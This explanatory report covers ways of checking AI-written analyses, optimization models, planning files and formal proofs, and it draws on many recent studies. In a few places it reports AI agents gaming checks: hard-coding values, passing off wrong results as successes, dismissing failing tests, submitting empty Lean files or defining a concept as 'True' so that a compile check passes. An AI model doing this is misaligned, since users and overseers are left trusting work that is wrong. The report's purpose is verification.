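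According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the thruster firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, so the error built up faster. The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on 23 September 1999. Later calculations with the corrected figures put it at 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft could not have survived below 80.

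Comparing the file with its specification would have revealed the error, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. A second calculation was available from the spacecraft's own software, which computed the same pushes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. In April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the files, they noticed that something was wrong with the data. Estimates based only on the spacecraft's radio signal also kept putting its path closer to the planet. The team discussed the discrepancies by e-mail instead of reporting them formally, and never resolved them.

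### Recomputing an AI system's answer

An AI-written analysis rarely comes with a grid study, but the person who receives it can apply the same ideas with four practical checks.

The first check is to copy the program and the original data to an empty folder, without any saved results, and run everything again. This exposes numbers that came from an earlier version of the code or that the AI typed in by hand. *MBABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, describes cases where agents entered fixed values instead of formulas. Comparing the values with the correct ones could not reveal this, because the values could be right until somebody changed an input.

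If an analysis reruns without errors, that is only weak evidence that its answer is right. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested AI agents on figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In the worst of four set-ups, 65% of the programs that ran and gave an output had a wrong answer, and in the best, 21% did.

Unit checks would have helped with some of those, since 7 of the 18 wrong answers in the best set-up had the wrong unit. The safest method is to store a unit with every number. A clinic program that misreads a bare "10" as patients per hour gives an average wait of six minutes instead of 50, and nothing looks wrong. If the program stores "10 minutes per patient", it cannot subtract patients per hour from that figure, so it either converts the figure or stops.

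The third check is to recompute the result independently, such as by comparing the queue simulation with the formula. Asking the same AI to try again is much less useful. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each task and found that, when they failed without any sign of trouble, they produced nearly the same wrong repair each time. Switching models helps only partly. Of the tasks on which either GPT-5 or Llama 4 failed in this way, both failed on about half. On sixteen tasks, only one of the four models tested failed this way, so a second model might have helped.

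Tests that an AI writes for its own code often repeat the code's mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 finite-element programs that agents had submitted as finished but that failed an outside benchmark. In 71 of them, the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption. One of these programs passed all of the agent's tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

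The fourth check is to read the result back with different tools from those that wrote it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, measured this in a system sold by his own company, Leni. An AI model edits a spreadsheet with a software library that can write formulas but cannot calculate them. Another program, LibreOffice, then calculates every formula, and a smaller AI model compares the values with the request.

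The check ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the spreadsheets were wrong. It caught 8 of the 40, with no false alarms, and the system repaired 6 of them. A warning from this check is worth acting on, but a pass adds little assurance, since about 8% of the spreadsheets that passed were still wrong, compared with about 10% of all the spreadsheets. When the model that had written the spreadsheet also made the comparison, successful repairs fell from 6 to 2. That result comes from single runs, but it fits the other evidence that authors are poor at checking their own work.

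Dastidar also works out when automatic checking and repair do more good than harm. Let p be the share of work that is correct to begin with, c the share of errors that the check catches, and r the share of caught errors that the system repairs. Let f be the share of correct work that the check wrongly flags, and b the chance that the system then spoils it. Checking helps only if

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

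In the spreadsheet test, p was about 0.9, c was 0.2 and r was 0.75, so the left side is 0.015, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. There were no false alarms, so the right side is zero. If the check had wrongly flagged 5% of the correct spreadsheets and the system had spoiled half of those, the loss would have been about 2.3 points, and the company would have done better without the check.

False alarms occur with other checkers. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) added an independent checker to AI agents that design mechanical parts. The checker held back eleven correct parts and three that were valid shapes but wrong, and it let four wrong ones through.

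### How well models find their own mistakes

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten AI agents working through a computer's command line checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but the checks also passed many wrong answers. After correctly detecting an error, the agents fixed it in only 49% of cases on average, with a range from 24% to 76% between models.

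Data analysis shows a similar pattern. *Fail Loudly* (2026) looked at 580 zero-scoring runs by an agent designed to verify its work repeatedly. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. The 70% is a share of failed runs, not the agent's overall error rate.

Errors from earlier work are even harder for agents to notice. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents, including one using Claude Opus 5.5, extend the same software in stages. After a stage failed, the agents did not notice the earlier errors in 95% of the stages that followed. They usually dismissed a failing result from their own final test, and they first checked whether the same test had failed before their changes in only 23 of 321 cases.

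Finding faults in an existing spreadsheet is also difficult. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 12% of debugging tasks. Newer models have since replaced it and may do better. Even so, the manager would be wise to give the check to a person or system that did not write the plan, and to withhold the original answer until the checker has produced a second one.

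### A correct answer to the stated problem

The original clinic plan, with its evenly spaced patients, would pass every check described here. Passing shows that the AI solved the stated problem to a known accuracy, but it is no evidence that the stated problem was the right one. If the engineer entered the wrong shape for the engine inlet, a finer grid only brings the result closer to the exact answer for the wrong shape.

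## Checking that the model states the problem that was asked

Somebody also has to compare the model with the request. For the clinic's queue, a person can read the two side by side. This is much harder with an input file of several hundred lines or a list of thirty constraints, especially if an AI system writes a new one every few minutes. Researchers have therefore built automatic checks for formulation errors in physical simulation, optimization and AI planning.

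### Reading the equations off an input file

Song and colleagues could check MOOSE input files automatically because each object in a file supplies one known term of the equations. In a file for heat flow through a wall, one object represents heat conduction, another represents the heat the wall stores as it warms up, and others set the conditions at its surfaces. If an AI system leaves out the storage term, the file may still run and produce smooth, plausible temperatures, but they will be those of a wall that has finished warming up.

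The researchers' checker has a table of these objects and their terms, so it can list the equations in a file without running the simulation or using a language model. It makes the same list from an expert's file and compares the two item by item, checking, for example, whether each term is there, whether its coefficient has the right value and whether each surface has the right kind of condition. If it cannot work out part of a file, it marks that part as unresolved instead of passing it.

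Two correct files can look different, so the researchers also tested the checker. They rewrote the experts' files in 962 ways that left the physics unchanged, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two, and the checker's verdict never changed. A simpler comparison of objects and values would have flagged 742 of these rewrites. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics. The checker flagged 1,286 of them and passed none of the other 27.

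The 220 requests used engineers' language, without naming any MOOSE objects, to describe problems such as heat conduction, elasticity and flow through porous rock. Three language models wrote a file directly from each request. In a second experiment, which included newer models, each model first wrote its interpretation of the request as a list of equations and conditions, then wrote the file.

| Language model | Files that ran | Of these, stated a different problem |
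|---|---|---|
| **Directly from the request** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) |
| **After writing down its reading** | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 132 | 75 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 52 (67%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 110 | 73 (66%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) |

In the first experiment, only 14% to 27% of requests produced a file that ran and passed every check. Wrong coefficients were the most common fault, in 104 of the 180 faulty files, followed by wrong boundary conditions, in 83.

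The OpenAI models ran with reasoning effort set to none, and every model had one attempt at each request. An engineer would probably let the model reason first, so these rates may overstate the errors in ordinary use. The two experiments differ in the age of their models, and the second also used a program to tidy up object and parameter names before the check. GPT-5.4 was tested in both, and its rate hardly changed. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra were tested under the same conditions, so the difference between 68% and 30% suggests that models can improve a great deal at this task, but that a newer model is not reliably better.

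The formulation errors usually changed the answer. The researchers ran the directly written files for 98 of the requests and compared the solutions with the experts'. Of the 63 faulty files they could compare, 56 gave a solution that was off by more than 1%. The median error was 1.93 times the size of the correct solution, close to the error of 2 that would result from reversing the sign of every value in the solution.

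Among the 48 files that passed every check, 6 were off by more than 1%. Two of these had errors of about 100% even though their equations were right. The solution changed within a layer about 0.3 millimetres thick, but the grid spacing in both the AI's files and the experts' was at least three times that. A grid refinement study would have revealed the problem, so a file that passes this check still needs solution verification. The researchers also had to correct reaction terms in 34 of the experts' 220 files.

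### Feedback based on a misreading

Outside a benchmark, there is no expert's file to compare with, so Song and colleagues also used the checker to compare each AI-written file with the model's own written interpretation of the request. They gave the model the checker's report and one chance to repair its file. As a control, they asked the same model to review the same file without the report.

For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, the files ended up further from the experts' files with the report than with the simple request to review. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B did better with the report, and two other models showed no clear difference.

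The harm came mostly from errors in the list of values the AI wrote down from the request. Suppose a request gives a conductivity of 30, and the AI writes 3 in its list but 30 in its file. The checker correctly reports that the file and the list disagree. The AI then changes the file to 3, so the two agree but both are wrong. GPT-5.4 mini's file scored lower after the report than before it in 35 cases, and 28 of them followed this pattern. For GPT-5.4, 30 of 54 such cases did. When the models reviewed their own files instead, the pattern appeared in none of GPT-5.4 mini's cases and two of GPT-5.4's.

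To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected the lists in three steps. The report became more useful at every step, and once they had fixed every error they could, it helped all three models more than their own review did. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate lists of the seven models on average, but it was still among those that the report hurt most. Judging the repairs by whether the files ran would also have been misleading, because slightly more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report than after its own review.

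This suggests that people should spend their time checking the written reading, which is shorter than the code and describes the problem instead of the software. A clinic manager who cannot read a simulation program can still object to the line "patients are seen in order of arrival" if urgent cases should go first. However, the experiment used the experts' files to correct the lists, so it did not measure how many errors a busy manager would notice.

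### An optimum for the wrong problem

Many plans come from optimization. The AI system describes a set of possible plans and a quantity to maximise or minimise, and a program called a solver finds the best plan in the set. The solver can often guarantee that no better plan exists, but the guarantee applies only to the problem as the AI system described it.

Suppose a workshop makes two products and has 100 hours of labour and 80 hours of machine time a week. The first product earns 40 dollars and takes two hours of labour and one of machine time. The second earns 30 dollars and takes one hour of each. If the workshop makes *a* of the first and *b* of the second, the problem is:

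maximise 40a + 30b

with 2a + b ≤ 100 (labour) and a + b ≤ 80 (machine time)

The best plan is to make 20 of the first product and 60 of the second, which uses all the labour and machine time and earns 2,600 dollars. If the AI leaves out the machine limit, the solver correctly solves the problem it is given, and the optimal plan becomes 100 of the second product for a profit of 3,000 dollars. The workshop cannot carry out this plan, because it needs 100 hours on a machine that is available for 80.

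*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 190 retail stock problems, each with 10 to 30 interacting limits. With one language model's formulations, the solver found a feasible plan in 91.1% of cases, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), identifies that language model as DeepSeek-V3.2 and reports that Claude Opus was correct 22.6% of the time. These results date from February 2026 or earlier, and the researchers designed the problems to be difficult, so newer models may do much better on everyday problems.

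Comparing the final profit with a known answer would not reveal every error. If the workshop has 120 hours of machine time, the correct and faulty models have the same solution, which is to make 100 of the second product for a profit of 3,000 dollars. The omission does no harm until someone reruns the faulty model with fewer hours, such as 80 after part of the machine breaks down. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, had specialists examine 6,292 AI-written optimization models. For some language models, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the right optimal value still contained a formulation error. Typical errors include allowing fractions of items that come only in whole units and turning "exactly two" into "at most two".

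The known answers may be wrong. Peran and colleagues report error rates of 15% to 54% in the answer keys of common benchmarks, which makes high and low scores on those benchmarks equally hard to interpret.

Asking the AI to look again does not help much. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three rounds to reflect on its errors in industrial optimization problems. It corrected 66.7% of the programs that had failed to run or that the solver had judged impossible to satisfy, but only 21.4% of those that ran and misstated the problem. The AI can learn from an error message that something is wrong, and often where, but it gets no such message when a program runs and solves the wrong problem.

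### Changing a number and watching the answer

A user can look for faults in the model by changing the problem. With no machine time, the workshop cannot make anything, so profit should fall to zero. The correct model gives zero, but the faulty one still gives 3,000 dollars because nothing in it depends on machine time. The user can run this check without knowing that the right answer to the original problem is 2,600 dollars. This is called a *metamorphic test*, and engineers also use such tests on simulators meant for what-if questions.

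Lian and colleagues automated the idea in ReLoop. A language model lists the limits, costs and revenues in the request. For each one, a program changes the number drastically, for example multiplying a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, and solves the problem again. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, ReLoop treats the limit or cost as probably missing and prompts the AI to repair the model. It treats a change of more than 30%, or a problem that becomes impossible, as evidence that the item is present. It logs anything in between. ReLoop also prompts the AI to keep all the numbers in a separate table so that the program can edit them.

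On the retail problems, ReLoop raised Claude Opus's share of correct models from 22.6% to 31.1%. Every program now ran, but more than two thirds were still wrong. On these complex problems, most of the improvement came from making the AI write out its reasoning and its mathematics before the code. The tests contributed more on problems with a single, local fault.

The 5% threshold can also cause false alarms. Suppose the workshop may use 200,000 litres of water a week and needs one litre per item. Multiplying the allowance by 0.001 leaves 200 litres, which is enough for 80 items. The profit does not change, so ReLoop would flag the water limit as possibly missing even though the model contains it.

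ReLoop limits the damage from such alarms by undoing any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%. Taken literally, that rule would also undo the correct repair in the workshop example, where restoring the machine limit lowers the profit by 13%, from $3,000 to $2,600. It therefore seems better to show the warnings to a person than to rely on automatic repair.

### Tests that a correct model cannot fail

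*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) replaces the thresholds with rules that follow from optimization theory. Each number in a request has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and the role determines how a correct model must respond when the number changes. For example, neither more machine time nor a higher profit on one product can lower the workshop's maximum profit. A model that breaks one of these rules must be wrong, however small the violation.

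Another test swaps all the numbers for two products that play the same role in the problem. This amounts to exchanging their names, so the total profit should stay the same. Suppose a unit error makes the workshop's code multiply the second product's profit by ten. The first tests miss this error because a higher profit per item still gives a higher total. But the faulty model gives a total of 24,000 dollars before the swap and 20,000 after it, while the correct model gives 2,600 both times.

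A stricter version of the test with zero machine time applies only when a change makes the whole problem impossible. If the workshop has promised a customer ten items, no plan is feasible without machine time, and a model that still returns one must be faulty.

Li and Hai planted errors in 326 correct models of textbook problems and ran their battery of tests on the results, once with a correct reference model available and once without. They also ran their own version of ReLoop's 5% rule, leaving out its repair step. The table gives the share of models each method flagged.

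| Planted error | Battery with a reference | Battery without one | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit left out | 43% | 0% | 87% |
| Limit reversed ("at least" for "at most") | 73% | 50% | 64% |
| Cost or profit term left out | 44% | 20% | 90% |
| Maximising and minimising swapped | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 39% | 39% | 78% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| None (correct model) | 0% | 0% | 55% |

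The last row is needed to interpret the others. The 5% rule found most of the missing limits, but it also flagged more than half of the correct models. Its warnings were almost useless for detecting a swap of maximising and minimising, because it flagged correct models nearly as often as models with that error. The battery missed many errors but flagged no correct model. With a reference available, it found 56.1% of errors of the five most basic kinds. It also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the optimal value unchanged, which a comparison with an answer key cannot reveal.

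Without a reference, the battery found none of the missing limits, because it had to take its list of limits from the model under test. Any limit missing from the model was also missing from the list. Li and Hai's software has a cruder safeguard, which a person can also apply by hand. It rejects a model that leaves out any number in the request, such as the workshop's 80 hours of machine time.

Li and Hai also proved that their tests cannot detect certain errors. One is doubling every profit, which leaves the best plan unchanged. They call this harmless, which is true for choosing a plan, but a budget based on the reported profit would be wrong. Another is an extra limit that has no effect at any of the values tested. A third is a single number that the code always multiplies by the same wrong factor, which the tests miss unless the swap test applies.

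Avoiding false alarms also depends on assigning the right role to each number. When a small language model assigned the roles, the battery flagged 155 of 562 models that gave the right answer. A review of all 155 found that about three quarters of the flags came from misread roles, such as treating the labour needed per item as a total requirement. The other flagged models were faulty and had reached the right answer by luck. Skipping tests where the assigned role disagreed with how the model used the number cut these flags from 155 to 13, but it also cut the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

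A language model can find more errors than the battery, but with more false alarms. In the same experiment, DeepSeek-V4-flash read each model and flagged 96.5% of those with wrong answers and 35.6% of those with right answers. Li and Hai suggest acting first on the battery's flags, which come with proof, and treating the language model's flags as advice.

### When the mathematics and the code agree

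An AI system often writes an optimization problem twice, first as mathematics for people to read and then as code for the solver. A manager who approves the mathematics may therefore be approving a different problem from the one the code states. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions using an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. It checks whether any plan satisfies only one of the versions, and whether both rank the plans in the same order. If the versions differ, the SMT solver usually produces a specific plan that shows the difference.

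One case concerns how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make from limited supplies of wood and steel. The mathematical formulation required at least as many planes as boats, but the code reversed this limit. Both gave the benchmark's answer, a profit of 623, because the best plan was to make 89 trains and nothing else. ReLoop passed the model, but ORSMT found the error by producing a plan with one plane and no boats, which the formulation allows and the code forbids.

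This check covers every possible plan, so it is much stronger than trying a few changes. It works for problems with linear constraints and a linear objective. It reached a decision within ten seconds on 94.6% of 3,034 benchmark problems, but it decided only 4 of 14 problems with more than a thousand constraints.

The mathematics and the code can agree and both be wrong. In another case, a tour operator wanted the cheapest mix of four packages, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality standards. The mathematics contained one capacity limit and the code contained both. Neither contained the quality standards, so the cheapest plan was to run no tours, at a cost of zero. ORSMT found the missing capacity limit and added it to the mathematics. The two versions then matched, but the cheapest plan was still to run no tours. The solver gave the correct plan, which costs 16,300, only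 after a comparison with the original request restored the quality standards.

In the overall results, too, mathematics and code that matched were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested ORSMT on six sizes of the older Qwen2.5 language model. It raised the share of outputs with matching mathematics and code from 43% to 88%, and the share of correct answers from 27% to 40%. More than half of the matching pairs still gave a wrong answer. Much of the gain in matching was easy to get, because ORSMT could replace missing or mismatched code with code generated from the mathematics, and vice versa. Proof checkers have a similar limit, since they accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem.

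Zhang and colleagues' method can also test a model against the request, but someone or something must first translate the request into formal requirements, and the translation can repeat the same misreading. In one trial on 654 pairs, the program confirmed all the translated requirements for 293 pairs and could not decide for 232.

A plainer method worked better. A language model compared 1,452 optimization models with the original requests. When it gave one overall judgement on each, it flagged 11 of the 576 models that had wrong answers. When it had to quote the sentence behind every constraint and list every requirement that had no constraint, it flagged 410 of the 576. It also flagged 373 of the 876 models with right answers, so a person would have to check which flags were correct. People can use the same procedure. In the workshop example, they would find no constraint for the sentence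 about machine time.

### Plans that work only in the generated model

In AI planning, the model is usually a *domain file* written in a language called PDDL. The file lists the available actions, with the conditions each requires and the changes it makes. A second file describes the starting situation and the goal. A program called a planner then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from that situation to the goal.

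Once the domain file exists, checking a plan is mechanical. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a program that checks, one action at a time, that each action is written correctly and that its conditions hold at that point, and then that the plan reaches the goal. Frontier language models are now strong at finding plans when given the domain file, and this kind of check will catch their failures. It cannot show whether the domain file describes the real situation.

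Suppose an AI system writes a domain file for a drone that delivers medicine, but omits the requirement that the battery be charged before takeoff. The planner produces a plan to load the medicine, take off, fly to the clinic and land. Every step is valid in the generated file, but in a correct file the plan would fail at takeoff if the battery were flat. *SPAR* (2025), a study of generated domain files for flying robots, notes of its own results that a plan that works in the generated domain is not necessarily one a robot could carry out.

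*SPAR* therefore tests each generated file in two directions against a reference file written by people. It first runs plans from the generated file in the reference, which reveals missing conditions, such as the battery. It then runs plans from the reference in the generated file, which reveals actions that the AI left out or made too difficult. For example, if the generated file let the drone take off only from its home base, a correct plan for the return flight would fail. A badly wrong file could pass either test alone. A file that allows every action at any time would pass the second test, and one that allows only a single safe plan would pass the first.

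*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) combines the results from the two directions into one score, called heuristic domain equivalence. A perfect score means only that the tested plans worked in both directions, so an error in an action that none of them used would go undetected. The two papers use "forward" and "backward" in opposite senses.

AI systems write these files better when they can work in stages. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-flash averaged 0.53 out of 1 across ten planning domains when it wrote each domain file in a single attempt, and 0.95 with a system that builds and refines the file step by step. Scores were much lower on Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, where the single attempts scored zero and the full system 0.47. The paper also measures how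 many of the reference file's conditions and effects the generated file contains. An extra condition in the generated file does not lower this measure, even if it makes a possible action impossible.

The file that describes the starting situation and the goal can be wrong too. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) accepts a generated problem file only if a planner finds a plan, a separate program confirms the plan, and a language model approves the file. It then compares the accepted files with the reference. Keeping the two results separate is sensible because a user with a new problem can run the acceptance checks but will have no reference to compare against.

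An organisation may have a record of plans it has already carried out, which is almost as useful as a reference. If the drone operator checks last month's successful deliveries against the generated file and one fails the check, the file is probably too strict. To find out whether the file is too lenient, somebody who knows the work has to read the plans it produces and look for a step that could not happen, such as taking off with a flat battery.

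## Checking what a formal proof proves

Tests cover only the cases somebody tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case. AI systems can now write proofs far longer than anyone could read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude took 11 days to write 13 million lines proving that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Nobody has to read those lines to trust them, because Claude wrote them in Lean, a programming language with a built-in *proof checker*.

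The checker's core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the definitions and assumptions in the file. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models, because nonsense does no harm if the checker rejects it.

The kernel cannot compare the theorem with what the user meant. The conclusion may still follow from an odd definition or a false assumption, so somebody has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading one line about ordinary arithmetic, but for a program or a plan it can mean reading thousands of lines.

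### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that it works. The AI writes a specification requiring that, for any input, each number in the output is no larger than the next one. It then writes a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no neighbours in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification and Lean accepts the proof.

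The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. This repair is easy to get wrong too. If the specification requires only that the same values appear, a program can return 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Requirement, besides being in order | Output that the specification allows |
|---|---|
| None | An empty list |
| As many numbers as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
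| Every number in the input, and no others | 1, 3 |
| Both of the last two requirements | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each number exactly as often as in the input | 1, 3, 3 only |

Even the last version of the specification may not be enough for the clinic. If the program sorts patients by urgency, the specification allows any order among equally urgent patients, so someone who came at nine could end up behind someone who came at ten. Writing a deliberately useless program and checking whether it satisfies the specification is a useful way to find such gaps.

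Mathematical statements can go wrong in the same way. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included, reaches a maximum. This means there is a point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every point y. One faulty version reverses the order and says that for every y there is an x with a value at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Another omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false. Lean accepts all three as well-formed. People would probably notice the false version when nobody could prove it, but the trivial version can be proved.

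### Easier versions of Erdős's problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. AI systems have solved many of these problems since 2025, so small differences in wording have mattered a lot.

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Problem 124 in Lean. The problem is whether, given a few whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 7, every large enough whole number is a sum of their powers, with each power used at most once. Each starting number d must be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1.

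Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, but two of them omit an important condition. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that without this condition the answer follows from an existing theorem called Brown's criterion. Take a list of whole numbers in increasing order, starting with 1. The theorem says that if no number on the list exceeds the sum of all earlier ones by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list.

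In the easier version, 1 counts as a power of each starting number, so the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. A short calculation shows that it always meets the criterion. For any later number x on the list, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The total for all three is therefore at least

(x − 1) × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = x − 1

so x exceeds the sum of the smaller numbers by at most 1. In the harder version 1 does not count as a power. The list then starts at 3, and the criterion no longer applies.

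Aristotle's proof was valid, and the translation into Lean seems to have been accurate too. Boris Alexeev, who ran the system, believed that the formal statement matched the conjecture on the website or was slightly stronger. The discrepancy was between Erdős's own papers, so comparing the Lean file with the website could not have revealed it. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the statement.

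The original statement of Problem 728 was somewhat misformulated, and mathematicians revised it before an AI system proved it, according to a summary of Tao's account in *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI* (2026). For Problem 367, Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the Lean proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Tao, quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

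Epoch AI, a research group, has built a benchmark in which a model must prove either an Erdős conjecture or its negation in Lean. Lean checks the proofs, so there is little doubt that they are valid, but an error in the formal statement of a conjecture could make it or its negation much easier to prove than Erdős's original question is to answer.

### How often AI translations change the meaning

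A simple precaution is to keep the theorem statements separate from the proofs. *Updates* (2026), a blog post about collections of AI-written proofs, recommends this, with two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the proofs against the approved statements. The AI then can't change a theorem unnoticed while it works on the proof. Human experts can approve the statements, which are much shorter than the proofs.

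Reviewers still have to read an AI's Lean translations. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a project that at first counted a translation as successful if Lean compiled it without errors. In the first run, all five files were empty. When the researchers then required at least one real declaration, the AI defined an article's central concept as simply "True". After they warned it against that, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem.

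*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors on 227 statements from university textbooks. The researchers asked AI systems to translate the statements without proving them. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, then graded each translation that compiled, and the researchers accepted it if both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Only GPT-5.2 graded the translations from the two newest systems.

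| Translator | Compiled | Compiled and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but they also raised the number of translations that compiled but failed the faithfulness test from 9 to 76. An AI can remove an error message by changing what the statement means. Three people reviewed all 67 rejected translations from the version with every tool, and a majority judged 54 unfaithful, so at least 27% of that version's compiling translations were wrong.

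One of these errors would be hard to spot without knowing Lean's mathematical library. The original statement was that a nonempty set of matrices, closed under multiplication and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Some matrices, such as the zero matrix, have no inverse, but the library defines their inverse as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity, so the Lean statement was false, although it looked almost the same as the original.

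The newest models seem to make far fewer errors. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did a second review of the 54 rejected translations from GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, they classified only 4 as real translation errors. This result probably understates the models' errors, since Opus reviewed its own work, both models may have seen the textbooks in training, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. In earlier audits of other systems, people found about 4% of accepted translations unfaithful.

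As translators improve, a judge's rejections become less useful to a person checking them, because a larger share are false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are bad, 8% of its rejections are correct.

Wrong arguments may also be harder to translate faithfully than right ones. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the incorrect ones. For example, when a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the system corrected the mistake because the step would not compile otherwise. An AI that formalizes a faulty plan might likewise correct it in translation and then produce a valid proof that the corrected plan works, even though people would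 carry out the original.

Software specifications are no easier to judge. In a 2026 experiment summarised by ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of programming problems, but only 81.3% of the problems had specifications that also passed the benchmark's own scoring, which compares them with a reference. Much of the apparent error rate therefore depends on what the assessor counts as the same specification as the reference.

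### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Programmers often look for bugs by *fuzzing*, running a small test program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude turn such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions of the no-crash guarantee, which the proof checker Rocq confirmed.

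| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test programs and the library code they run | Library functions that none of them runs |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that cause none of these |
| Computer | A model of a RISC-V chip running Linux, with one thread and fixed memory | Other chips, several threads, or a real machine that differs from the model |

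This guarantee is much stronger than fuzzing's because it covers every input in the range instead of a sample. It is also narrower than the word "verified" suggests. A sorting library that returned an empty list for every input could pass, as long as it never crashed. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Claude patched some of the bugs it found, and a proof about a patched program does not cover the older copies that people still use.

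Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind verified more specific properties in *AlphaProof Code*, which covers the machine code of the messaging protocol Signal. One of these properties is *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Anyone relying on the result still has to trust those 26,000 lines, but they are only 0.4% of the length of the proof.

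### Bugs outside the specification

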